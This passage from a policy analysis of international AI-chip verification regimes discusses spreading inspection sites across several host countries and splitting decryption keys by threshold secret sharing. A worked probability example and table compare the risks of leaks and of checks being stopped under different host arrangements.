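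These measures also give a government less reason to apply pressure. If Washington knew that closing a site in Geneva would only move the work to another city within a month, it would gain little from a tariff on Switzerland, and imposing one would show Beijing that Washington wanted the checks to stop. But no design can keep the checks going if both governments want them to end, and in Korea both armies eventually acted as though they wanted the inspections there to end.

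### Several hosts and split keys

Harack and colleagues suggest neutral sites in several jurisdictions, so that another site could repeat an important check if somebody challenged the first result. Several sites would also reduce the effect of tariffs and sanctions aimed at one country.

But more sites mean more places to break into. If each site holds a complete, readable copy of a secret, a spy has to break into only the least secure one. The usual solution is to encrypt the file and split the key, so that each site stores the whole encrypted file but only part of the key.

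One method, secret sharing, can be illustrated with a straight line on a graph. Suppose the key is 7, the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and the line rises by 3 with each step to the right. The first host receives the height after one step, 10. The second receives 13 and the third 16. Any two hosts can draw the line through their points and find the 7. One host alone has a single point, and a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and do the arithmetic in remainders, so one host's share reveals nothing about the key.

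Split keys limit the damage if a government pressures one host to leak or arrests one key holder. They would be most useful for sealed records kept in case of a later dispute. If opening those records required the Prover's key, the Prover could suppress the evidence by withholding the key. Letting any two of three hosts open them under agreed conditions would prevent any single government from blocking an investigation.

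Harack and colleagues discuss the trade-off in choosing how many shares to require for systems that would license chips to run, and their warning applies here too. If every key holder must take part, each one has a veto, and an attacker who destroys one of five keys stops the system for good. Requiring fewer shares makes the system harder to disable but easier to corrupt.

Splitting a secret also protects it only in storage. To run a check, a machine has to decrypt the file, and for those minutes the whole secret is in one country. During that time, the parties depend on confidential computing and their own guards.

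### A worked example

Nobody knows how likely a real host is to give way, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose each host has a 20% chance of being bent at some time during the agreement, and that what happens to one host has no effect on the others.

With one host, the chance of a leak is 20%. If three hosts each hold a full copy, the secret is safe only if all three resist, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. The chance of a leak is therefore 48.8%, more than double the chance with one host.

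Splitting the key among three hosts so that a leak requires two of them cuts the risk to 10.4%, about half that of a single host, assuming each host independently has a 20% chance of being bent. The chance that exactly two are bent is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8, or 9.6%, and the chance that all three are is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

The assumption that the hosts are independent is weak. The American chip rule applies to data centres everywhere, China's October controls would reach manufacturers in every country, and a sanction on the attestor's director would worry banks in all three hosts. If there is a 10% chance that one campaign bends all three, and the hosts otherwise face separate pressure as before, the risk with split keys becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.104, or 19.4%. The risk with a single host, which the same campaign would also bend, becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%.

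The table adds the chance that the checks stop, using the same 20% for a host that refuses to cooperate.

| Arrangement | Leak, hosts independent | Stoppage, hosts independent | Leak, with shared campaign | Stoppage, with shared campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One host | 20% | 20% | 28% | 28% |
| Three hosts, a full copy at each | 48.8% | 0.8% | 53.9% | 10.7% |
| Three hosts, any two can open | 10.4% | 10.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
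| Three hosts, all three must open | 0.8% | 48.8% | 10.7% | 53.9% |

Giving each host a full copy suits material that would do little harm if it leaked, such as cryptographic commitments, because the checks would almost never stop for lack of it. Requiring all three hosts suits a secret that the parties would rather lose than expose. Requiring two is a compromise, and it is the only three-host arrangement that protects better than a single host against both leaks and loss of access.

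### Why more hosts help less than they seem to

Splitting the key among three hosts cuts the risk of a leak by almost half if the hosts are independent, but by less than a third with the shared campaign. In the shared-campaign case, going from three hosts to five, of which three must be bent, lowers the risk only from 19.4% to 15.2%. No number of hosts can bring it below 10%, because the campaign bends them all.

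Real hosts may have more in common than the example assumes. Switzerland and Singapore have both ordered American F-35 fighters, would both probably fill a site with Nvidia chips, and both trade heavily with China, despite their different regions, laws and diplomatic traditions. A third host would reduce the risk more if it depended on other suppliers and markets, even if its officials had less experience.

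A badly chosen host makes matters worse, however. If one host has a 20% chance of being bent and the other two have a 50% chance each, the chance that at least two are bent is 35%, leaving out the shared campaign. The parties would be safer with the one strong host alone. Diversity is worth having only among countries that could each do the job reasonably well.

Reducing the shared risk may be easier than adding countries. If spare hardware, advance payment and a licence for the whole store cut the chance of a successful campaign from 10% to 5%, the risk with three hosts and split keys falls from 19.4% to 14.9%. Adding two more hosts instead would lower the risk slightly less, and the parties would have to negotiate two more headquarters agreements and guard two more buildings.
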